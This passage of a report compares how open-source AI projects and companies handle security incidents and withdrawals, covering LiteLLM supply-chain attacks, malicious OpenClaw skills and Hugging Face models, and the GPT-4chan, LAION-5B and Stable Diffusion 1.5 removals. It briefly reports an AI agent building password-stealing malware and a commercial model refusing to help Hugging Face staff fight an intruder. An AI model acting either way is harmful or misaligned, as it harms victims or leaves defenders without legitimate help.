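The tools that volunteers run on the Foundation's servers took much longer to return. The Foundation warned that their operators might need time to make their own changes. Many tools were still offline on the afternoon of 22 October. According to the status log, they were mostly restored at 17:36 UTC on 27 October, just over six days after the PHP release. The decision to switch them off had been quick, so nearly all of this time went into repairs and checks.

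Some anti-vandalism bots normally run on the same services. If any were offline that week, human patrollers would have had more work, as they did during ClueBot NG's breakdowns in 2011.

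## How open-source AI projects respond to security incidents

Restoring a damaged Wikipedia page protects every reader at once. The operators of sites where AI developers download software and models can remove a malicious file within minutes, but this does not protect people who have already downloaded it. They still have a copy and may have other damage to repair.

Companies control many open-source AI projects, so those projects are not volunteer communities in the sense used here, even though outsiders can read the code and suggest changes. The table lists who could make urgent decisions in the cases below.

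| Project | What it provides | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Python Package Index (PyPI) | The main download site for Python software, including most AI libraries | Staff of a nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation |
| PyTorch | A library for building and training models | A foundation, since 2022 |
| LiteLLM | A library and server that let programs use many companies' models in one format | The company that makes it |
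| OpenClaw | An AI agent that runs on its users' own computers | Its creator, Peter Steinberger, and a few maintainers (early 2026) |
| Hugging Face | The main download site for open-weight models | The company of the same name |
| Ray | Software that spreads AI work over many machines | Mainly Anyscale, a company that Ray's creators founded |

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. Each time, the malware stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, points out that LiteLLM's server keeps a team's keys for many model providers in one database. A single infected server could therefore expose them all.

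The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, according to the project. The company FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, also tracked activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. By 13:03, someone using the owner's account had closed a public warning there, and hundreds of bots had flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the account.

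Central control did little to help LiteLLM while attackers seemed to hold its owner's account. However, PyPI's staff can quarantine a package without the project's agreement, and people then can't install it. The table shows how long the quarantine took, with three other removals for comparison. Telnyx is another Python package that the same attackers compromised in March, and Docker images are ready-to-run copies of LiteLLM that the company publishes on a separate site. The March times come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which rounds them to the minute.

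| Case in 2026 | Publication to notice | Notice to removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, October, on PyPI | about 1 h 20 min | about 25 min | 1 h 44 min |
| LiteLLM, October, Docker images | about 1 h 15 min | about 1 h 20 min | 2 h 34 min |

Users downloaded the malicious March versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. At a steady rate, about 56,000 of those downloads would have happened in the 72 minutes after the first report. In that time, PyPI's staff had to read the report, check it and decide what to do. There is no sign that anybody disagreed.

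LiteLLM reported a much shorter exposure of "about 40 minutes", but PyPI's figure is more believable. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute. Even if every install had fetched a malicious version, 40 minutes would have produced only about 80,000 downloads.

PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically. It gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted researchers, and enough weight triggers a quarantine without a decision by staff. The Telnyx quarantine still took 45 minutes longer than the manual quarantine of LiteLLM. LiteLLM is very widely used and drew 13 reports from worried users, so enough reports about Telnyx may have taken longer to accumulate.

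LiteLLM's own employees handled the October attack. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company noticed the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC (6 a.m. in California) and had the PyPI version frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed online for almost another hour because colleagues first had to wake the people with access to them. A few managers can decide faster than a large community, but they may all be asleep at the same time, which is less likely for volunteers spread around the world.

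Once the company suspected that the attacker controlled some GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. A project run by consensus could hardly have taken such a drastic step that morning unless it had authorised someone in advance to act.

The longest delay came before the attack. On 27 May an employee accidentally published a master key to one of the company's internal tools. The company soon noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, and the attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was published. The decision to cancel the key was quick and correct, but as with the missing Copy Fail backports, nobody seems to have been responsible for carrying it out.

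The company had also relaxed a safeguard so that it could publish fixes more often. Normally, a special account tied to a device in its office had to approve each release, but in the week of the attack, any two engineers could approve one. Jensen and Wang thought the attacker had enough access to remove the stricter rule anyway, so keeping it might not have helped.

Noticing an attack can take much longer, as an older case shows. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a component that PyTorch's nightly test versions needed. The package was available from 25 December, but PyTorch's developers learned of it only on the afternoon of 30 December, according to their own notice. They withdrew the affected test versions and warned users by the next day. The attack was probably harder to spot because it happened during the Christmas holidays and affected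 a version that few people use.

Malicious releases reach many users immediately. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch whatever version is newest. Organisations that take weeks to install a security fix may therefore have automatic systems that install a malicious release within minutes. PyPI recommends setting these systems to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. This would have protected users from both attacks on LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent fixes, so some update tools exempt them.

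### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Users can extend the OpenClaw agent with "skills", add-ons they download from a site called ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media accounts.

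The security company Secure Blink dates the first wave of at least 14 malicious skills to 27–29 January. On 1 and 2 February another company, Koi Security, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It reported them for removal, according to SC Media. By 3 February OpenClaw's creator had added a feature that let users report suspicious skills.

The scale of the attack on ClawHub took several days to uncover, whereas the first report about LiteLLM, a PyPI package, came after 79 minutes in March. PyPI had offered a reporting feature since 2024 and worked with researchers who regularly scanned its packages, while ClawHub added a reporting feature only after the attack. ClawHub's creator needed nobody's agreement and reacted within a day or two of the audit, so the delay came from noticing the problem late rather than from deciding what to do.

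The cleanup was incomplete at first. In *ClawHavoc*, the Chinese security company Antiy found that ClawHub's operators had hidden some malicious skills from search but missed others. Antiy counted at least 1,184 malicious skills, more than three times as many as Koi had. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later reported that ClawHub had removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

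OpenClaw then delegated most of the screening to software, announcing that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills that appear harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day, in case a harmless one has changed.

Automatic blocking is sensible here for the same reason that Wikipedia lets a bot revert edits. A harmless skill blocked by mistake loses some downloads until a person corrects the error. Wrongly approving a skill is more dangerous, and OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the scanner was "not a silver bullet" because some cleverly hidden malicious instructions might get through. In June, ClawHub added the chipmaker Nvidia as another screening partner.

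### Malicious models on Hugging Face

A model file can also contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two such models. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours and improved its scanner, according to Candid.Technology and *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks.

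The 24 hours are counted from the report, so they exclude the time the models had already been online. ReversingLabs noted that Hugging Face's scanner had examined both models and had not marked them as unsafe. If outside researchers had not looked, the models might have stayed on the site much longer.

Two cases from November 2026 suggest that Hugging Face still removes malicious models quickly once it knows of them. On 24 November an AI agent published a fake model that stole passwords and keys. Five hours later the same account published another, and the site gave no warning about it. That day Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The security company JFrog, which investigated the case, found no sign of real victims.

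In the other case, the problem took longer to notice. On 26 November, a researcher scanned all of Hugging Face's public models, about 3.27 million, and found five malicious ones. One account had uploaded two of them on 22 and 24 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the five had 2,428 downloads before Hugging Face disabled them, and that the number was still rising when the researcher published the results on 27 November.

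The scan found five malicious models out of 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. It counted only those it could detect, so the true number may be higher.

### Damage that removal cannot undo

One of the five models was still available on Ollama, another download site, after Hugging Face removed it. Each site's operator can delete only its own copy. The same would be true of a model withdrawn because of what it can do. Most operators will agree to remove a file that contains a hidden malicious program, but they may be less willing to remove a model because of its capabilities.

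Removing a bad release does not help people who have already installed it. After the October attack on LiteLLM, users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling an older version, because installing over them was not enough. They also had to replace every password and key that the infected computer could reach.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that users had downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times, and that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of its release. PyPI had stopped distributing the release almost three hours before that. But users who had installed it on the first day remained exposed until they had replaced the last stolen key, which might take days in a large company.

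Warning users therefore matters as much as removing the malicious code. LiteLLM published an account of the October attack the same day, including the exact hours the malicious version was available, so users could work out whether they had installed it. In March, its warning listed the safe versions and explained how to check them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the company released a new clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack. Koi published a tool for finding malicious OpenClaw skills on a user's computer.

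A precise warning may cover too short a period. According to SOCRadar, an analysis published in August concluded that exposure in the March attack began before the malicious versions reached PyPI. Users who checked only the hours listed in the first warnings could have wrongly thought they were safe.

### The dispute over Ray

In all of these cases, everyone agreed that the malicious files had to be removed, but Anyscale and its critics disagreed about whether Ray had a flaw at all.

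In 2023 security researchers reported five problems in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, let anyone who could reach a Ray server over the network run programs on it without logging in. Anyscale replied that Ray is meant to run the programs people send it. The company regarded the lack of a login as a design decision, and its documentation told users to keep Ray inside a protected network. The public CVE entry, which rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, was therefore labeled "disputed".

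In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray servers exposed to the internet since at least September 2023. The attackers stole keys and used the servers' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that labeling the flaw "disputed" had made matters worse, because many security scanners ignore disputed flaws and so didn't warn the owners.

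Anyscale had a reasonable case for not adding a login to Ray. Many internal programs rely on the surrounding network for protection, and a login could have broken existing systems. It might also have encouraged people to connect Ray to the internet, where attackers could exploit any other flaw. But by March 2024 it was clear that many users had not followed the documentation, and they were in danger even if Ray worked as intended.

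Anyscale's decision delay was short by the definition used here, because the company considered the report and chose not to change the software. The disagreement delayed protection because Anyscale acted as if users needed help only if Ray was faulty. After Oligo's report, it quickly released a tool that let users check whether their servers were exposed. It could have released the tool four months earlier, in November 2023, without conceding that Ray had a flaw.

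Ray's developers added an optional login in late 2025, about two years after the dispute began. By then Oligo had reported a second wave of attacks and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. One company made the decision, so the need for consensus cannot explain the delay. A community with more say might have pressed for a login sooner, or it might have split over the question.

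### How long ordinary repairs take

Security emergencies that make the news may not show how projects usually respond. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covers flaws in software components that 52 language-model projects depend on. Developers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before they became public. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws.

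Fifteen days is far too slow for a critical flaw that attackers want to use, because Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for serious flaws. But most of the flaws had a fix before disclosure, so in those cases the main risk to users was installing it late. Noticing the flaws took by far the longest, as the median flaw had been in the code for 56 months before anyone disclosed it.

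Python packages in general seem to do somewhat worse. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports on 686 PyPI packages. Developers fixed about 41% of the reported flaws only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months. The two samples come from different periods and kinds of software, so the gap is weak evidence that AI projects are faster.

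Commercial software makers are not obviously faster. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed the search for vulnerabilities, uses 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from private report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. These times are measured from an earlier point than those for the AI components, so the two cannot be compared directly. But medians so close to the limit suggest that many companies work towards the deadline.

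Some flaws in AI software may also be harder to repair than others. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 116 vulnerabilities. In 41 of them, the danger passed through the model itself, for example because the software relied too heavily on the model's output. These were substantially harder for existing automatic repair tools to fix, although human programmers may not have the same difficulty.

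None of these studies separates deciding from programming. LiteLLM's reports on its ordinary faults show more clearly how a finished fix can be slow to reach users. In one case, its developers fixed a fault that could use up a server's memory on 3 September 2026, but only in the next version. Two days later, the company declared the current version stable without the fix. That version repeatedly crashed one customer's servers between 7 and 9 September, and the company backported the fix on 9 September. The kernel developers had similarly left older versions without the Copy Fail fix, so having a company in charge does not prevent such gaps.

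On 27 October 2026, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will offer fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release, so that users have time to upgrade before attackers can study the patch. As with PHP's advance release to vendors, any recipient could leak the fix.

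## Releasing and withdrawing open models and datasets

People can do harm with an open-weight model even if its files contain no malicious code. After the attacks on LiteLLM, users could delete the infected files and change their passwords, but nobody can delete a model from the computer of someone who wants to misuse it. A model's makers therefore have their best chance to prevent harm before they release it.

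### How BigScience decided to release BLOOM

According to *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,000 volunteer researchers worked in the BigScience project between May 2021 and July 2022 to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. They trained it on a French public supercomputer.

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes the limited form of consensus that the project's participants used. Before moving forward, they had to address every concern from people who were directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. Other participants could comment but could not hold up the work. The chairs of the project's 30 working groups were supposed to tell each other about decisions that concerned more than one group.

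The project's ethical charter was harder to agree on. Discussions of values became emotional, and the organisers struggled to get most participants involved. They eventually adopted the charter through a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for ethical debates.

The terms of release took several rounds of discussion. Participants first considered banning commercial use, as Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs*. But they found commercial use hard to define and often irrelevant to whether an application was harmful. Instead they wrote a licence that lets anyone use BLOOM free of charge but restricts certain uses. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports 13 such restrictions. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the restrictions too.

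The licence is dated 19 May 2022, about a year after the project began. In late June, Jernite and colleagues still described the end of training as a future event, so the debate over the licence probably did not delay the release. The participants also used the time to design tests of the model's abilities and biases, and to list unsuitable uses. Slow agreement is a safeguard only if people use the time to look for problems like these.

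In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one user objected to a clause that requires people to disclose when a text is machine-generated. The user worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which presumably would not work if the text came with a notice. The BLOOM project could still publish the licence and collect criticism for later versions.

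BigScience also had a deadline and a final decision-maker, which kept its discussions from going on indefinitely. The supercomputer was available only for a limited time, so the groups had to do many tasks in parallel that they would have preferred to do one after another. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that Hugging Face coordinated the project, that 12 to 45 people worked on it full time, and that the company's chief scientific officer had the last word.

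A developer from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that also builds open models with volunteers, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees had taken a lot of work and time. The developer thought that guiding dozens of people requires compromise more than agreement. EleutherAI's own core team listens to users of its two most popular tools but makes the decisions itself.

### Who decides on releases today

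Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. Companies such as Meta made decisions about their models with little outside involvement before release. Research institutes such as Ai2 in the United States and AI Singapore controlled their own models, although they depended on partners and donors. Ten German organisations shared the work on OpenGPT-X under a grant agreement. In the Polish SpeakLeash community, which had about 100 active members in its online chat, the founders made the critical decisions about training.

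The Swiss model Apertus also comes from public institutions, namely two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre. Some groups train models on computers that belong to many owners, which could in principle spread control more widely. But a company such as Prime Intellect may still organise the training and publish the result.

Companies, many of them Chinese, make the strongest open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). No volunteer community has yet had to decide whether to release or withdraw one of the most capable models of its time. Any judgement of how well one would decide is therefore partly extrapolated from BLOOM, smaller models and software projects like Debian.

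Volunteers still have a lot of influence after a release, because they modify models and publish the results, but they rarely maintain a model for years. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier findings that users gather around a new model and soon move on to the next, and that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of the downloads. An old model is therefore unlikely to have anyone like Debian's security team to track its faults and warn its users.

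### GPT-4chan, 2022

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had trained it on posts from a message board known for racist and other hateful content. His bots had already used the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board. The safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner alerted a Hugging Face staff member on the day of the release, according to the online magazine The Gradient.

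Hugging Face's chief executive said in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post*, on the model's page, that the company had decided to keep the model "after a lot of internal debate". The page had to carry clear warnings, and the company switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in their browsers. He thought researchers could learn from the model, and said the company was working on a way to restrict access to such models.

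Several users replied that it made no sense to leave the model open while Hugging Face built the restriction. The company then rushed out this feature, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access to the model altogether. It did so no later than 21 June, 18 days after the first alert, and probably much sooner.

By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had made it available elsewhere. One user put it on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the thread where others were asking for its removal. Hugging Face had made the model slightly harder for casual visitors to find, but anyone who followed the discussion could still get it.

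Delaying the release would have been more effective. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face in advance, when the access restriction was not ready. One of its employees later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. Kilcher could also have kept the model private and sent it to researchers on request, as he offered to do with his records of the bots' conversations.

### LAION-5B, 2023–2024

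LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, published it for research, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 cases (Thiel 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

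LAION took down the dataset on 19 December, the day it learned of the report. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary in a notice the same day. The decision was easy because the material was illegal and LAION needed no one else's approval.

Earlier warnings had achieved much less. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that someone flagged a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and that an engineer who had worked on the dataset answered only in March 2023. In 2021, LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged in a public chat that there was no guarantee its filters had caught everything. The withdrawal came sixteen months after the first known report of a suspicious entry, but for nearly all of that time LAION did not know how serious the problem was.

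LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of Thiel's findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or even months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. LAION had a good point, because a private warning could have ended the distribution earlier. Software developers need a flaw kept secret while they write a fix, but a publisher can take down a dataset within minutes.

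Repairing the dataset took much longer than deciding to withdraw it. LAION published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024, 255 days after the withdrawal. It could not legally look at the images, so it needed lists of digital fingerprints from child-protection organisations and from Thiel. The main lists arrived between February and April. LAION found 2,236 suspect links by comparing fingerprints, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report, and removed them without opening any. Many of these links were probably already dead.

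The cleaned version created another danger because, as with a security patch, anyone could compare it with the original to find what had been removed. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that the comparison would not single out the illegal ones.

404 Media reported in December 2023 that many existing copies of the dataset were available online. LAION urged their owners to delete or clean them, and later to switch to the new version, but could not make them do so. Researchers who want a lawful dataset have a strong reason to switch, but anyone looking for the illegal images would want to keep the old copy.

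### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Thiel's report also recommended that distribution of models trained on LAION-5B should stop "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The best-known of these models was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had published on Hugging Face.

Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, 254 days after LAION withdrew the dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. Runway said it had planned the removal because it no longer maintained the model. If that is true, the decision may have had little to do with Thiel's report.

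One company could have deleted the page at any time, so the delay had nothing to do with consensus. None of the companies involved seems to have thought the decision was theirs to make. Hugging Face said that it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The thread *Legal issue(s)* records that in an earlier dispute over the rights to the model, Hugging Face had also left it online, with a warning, while waiting for a formal legal request. Civitai, another site that offered the model, said it would act only on evidence of misuse.

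Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before its removal, though a program may download the same model many times. Many people and programs clearly still relied on it, and they soon found replacements. One volunteer account had a copy on the site by 7 September, nine days after the original disappeared. Two readings of the copy's download counter showed 3.77 million and 2.36 million.

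Other users uploaded copies too. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172 presented one as an archive of the model Runway had taken down. In aki0327's forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, when a user could not open Runway's old page, somebody recommended the volunteer account's copy because it had the same content. Civitai still had the model and hundreds of modified versions.

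The table compares the three withdrawals.

| Withdrawn item | Who withdrew it | Time from warning to withdrawal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Hugging Face | At most 18 days | Copies on other sites |
| LAION-5B | LAION | Less than a day from learning of Stanford's report | Copies that others had downloaded |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway | 254 days | Identical copies on the same site, and hundreds of modified versions elsewhere |

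Licences did not solve the problem either. The makers of Stable Diffusion had adapted their licence from BLOOM's, according to *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, so it restricted harmful uses. People who wanted to make abusive images ignored the restrictions. A licence can influence companies and researchers who care about their reputation or fear a lawsuit, but they are rarely the people who would do the worst things with a model.

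### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Models can also reappear on another site after one site bans them. In 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from its payment processors. People had used the models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

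In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The modified version's creator had stripped out the safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that similar models were still on the site a month later, including others by the same creator. In July the site had offered more than 6,500 models without safeguards.

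Hugging Face bans models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. But a model without safeguards also answers harmless questions that the original would refuse, so its creator may have had another purpose. The company did not explain why it removed one model and left the others. If it has no clear rule, its staff have to judge each case separately, which takes time and can lead to inconsistent decisions.

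### Why a fast withdrawal may not end the danger

When a software project publishes a security fix, the people at risk can usually install it and have good reason to, though many are slow. With a dangerous model, the person holding a copy may want to cause harm, and the possible victims have nothing to install. They can therefore remain exposed indefinitely, however quickly the publisher acts.

People can also run a downloaded model offline, so the publisher cannot switch it off or see how they use it. They can modify it too. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reported that a public copy of a DeepSeek model, altered to stop it refusing requests, was as capable as the original but hardly ever refused harmful requests. A publisher can add better safeguards to a new version, but not to such copies.

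An example with assumed numbers shows how much difference a quick withdrawal can still make. Suppose people download a popular model 10,000 times an hour, slightly more often than they downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its last month on Runway's page, and a little-known model 100 times an hour. Suppose also that each download has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading somebody to publish a copy elsewhere. After *n* downloads, the chance that no such copy exists is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

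| | Popular model | Little-known model |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads after 6 hours | 60,000 | 600 |
| Downloads after 6 days | 1,440,000 | 14,400 |
| Chance that nobody has republished it after 6 hours | 0.2% | 94% |
| Chance that nobody has republished it after 6 days | practically 0% | 24% |

Withdrawing the popular model after 6 hours instead of 6 days prevents 96% of the downloads from the original page. But about six people will already have published copies, and anyone can get the model from them. The publisher would need to act within about 42 minutes to have an even chance that no copy is in circulation. Even a company with a single decision-maker would find that difficult, and a group that has to discuss it first would almost certainly be too late.

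Speed matters more for the little-known model. Withdrawing it within 6 hours would probably remove it from public view completely, but withdrawing it after 6 days would probably fail.

Both assumptions could be wrong in ways that make withdrawal less useful. Interest in a new model is often greatest at the start. If the download rate halved every day, withdrawing the popular model after 6 hours would prevent 84% of the downloads instead of 96%. People are also more likely to republish a model if they expect it to be banned. GPT-4chan had several public copies after about 1,400 downloads, which suggests a republishing rate much higher than 1 in 10,000.

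How much a partial withdrawal helps depends on who would cause the harm. Making copies fewer and harder to find should reduce harm from many casual users, such as people who generate abusive images because a tool is easy to find. But a single skilled group that could cause a disaster with the model would need only one remaining copy.

### The case for waiting and the case for openness

The main argument for caution is that nobody can reverse a release. This argument is strongest when a model has new and poorly understood abilities, because a month of testing may reveal a danger that nobody expected.

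After his investigation, Thiel argued that many AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market" (Fortune, 2023). He thought a dataset like LAION-5B should at most have been part of a research project, and that nobody should have released it openly without much more careful checks. He told 404 Media that LAION could have used a method similar to his to look for known illegal images before publication. LAION had used filters, but apparently without consulting child-safety experts.

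The dates support him. After the withdrawal, LAION needed about four months to obtain the main lists of fingerprints. If it had waited for them before publishing the dataset, researchers would have lost less time than they did in 2024, when the dataset was offline for more than eight months. Waiting would also have kept many of the links out of the copies people still have.

LAION drew a different lesson from the same events, arguing that openness was the safest approach for datasets because anyone could inspect them and report problems. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Companies that keep their training data secret may have the same problem, and outsiders would have no way to find out. But openness did not lead to a quick discovery in this case, and LAION could not remove the links from existing copies.

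Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, a commercial model refused to help Hugging Face deal with an intruder in its systems, so the company's staff turned to GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). If Z.ai had still been deciding whether to release GLM 5.2, the defenders would have had one fewer option.

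Whether a release is too risky also depends on what people can already download. Kilcher defended GPT-4chan on these grounds, asking his critics for a concrete harm that people could cause with his model but not with older public ones, or even with a simple list of swear words. This is a reasonable test, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available.

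But GPT-4chan did not clearly pass it. The Gradient replied that Kilcher had already trained the model to produce hate speech, which made such speech easier to generate for people who lacked the skill or patience to train a model themselves. In 2026, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, made a similar point about the models for cyberattacks. He said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that a site offering the finished product makes it available to far more people.

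To measure the risk a new model adds, a project would need to compare what people can do with it to what they could do with the best tools already available. The project should also compare the new model with those from a year or two earlier. Otherwise, if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release will seem acceptable, although the total increase over several years may be large.

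A volunteer project can use such a comparison to decide how long to deliberate. A long debate over a small model that adds almost nothing to what is available mostly delays useful research. If a model has abilities that no other open model has, a few objectors who insist on more tests may be very valuable, even if they turn out to be wrong. But the delay protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable model, and the companies that now make the strongest open models do not need the volunteers' consent to publish one.

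## How quickly companies with central control respond

Kernel developers took nine days to fix Copy Fail after they learned of it, and PHP's developers took 71 days to fix PHP2Shell after the report in August. Large software companies often take about as long as PHP did, although their managers can order someone to write a fix. Companies that run AI models on their own servers can withdraw a bad update in a day or so, but they have sometimes taken weeks or months to notice a problem.

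### Repair times at software companies

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, plus another 14 if a fix is nearly ready. Schoen (2022) gave average repair times for 346 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Since 2025, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has also listed the team's current reports. The 2026 averages below come from the repair times listed there as of 3 November.

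| Developer | Flaws fixed, 2019–2021 | Average days | Flaws fixed, 2026 | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 25 | 25 | 5 | 21 |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 9 | 48 |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 11 | 52 |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 10 | 73 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 2 | 14 |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 5 | 36 |

Linux had the shortest average in the earlier period and the second shortest in 2026. Microsoft's 14-day average is based on only two flaws. Google Project Zero recorded an average of about 90 days for 12 Windows flaws reported between June and December 2025, so it is too early to say that Microsoft has become faster.

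Developers probably treat these reports as more urgent than most, because they trust Project Zero's work and know that it will publish if they miss the deadline. The researchers also choose what to examine, and one slow repair can shift an average based on five or ten flaws. The averages also leave out flaws that are still open. Apple had 33 of those on 3 November, and ten had already been open for 70 days. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of these dated from 17 March, so Google did not always quickly repair flaws that its own researchers reported.

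The comparison also favours Linux because it measures the Linux response only up to the upstream fix, before other suppliers deliver it to users. Microsoft sends a Windows fix straight to users, and the list gives the same date for the fix and the first protected device. For the five kernel flaws, the date of the first protected device is unknown. Willis (2025), who announced the list, calls the wait between an upstream fix and its delivery by other suppliers the "upstream patch gap". With Copy Fail, users of older kernels waited another 29 days because of this gap.

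Schoen could separate the two stages for web browsers, because their source code is public.

| Browser | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Google) | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| Firefox (Mozilla) | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| WebKit (Apple) | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |

Google and Apple spent more than four-fifths of the time getting a finished fix to users. The 25 days for Linux probably end when the fix becomes public. If so, both companies made their fixes public sooner than the kernel developers did. Central control may therefore have helped them decide and write fixes quickly, but they then lost that time waiting for scheduled releases. Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow for a similar reason, since it normally publishes updates once a month.

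Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers some evidence that companies are faster. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. By May, the projects' developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably excludes the 455 flaws still unpatched. Meanwhile, companies using an Anthropic security product had patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

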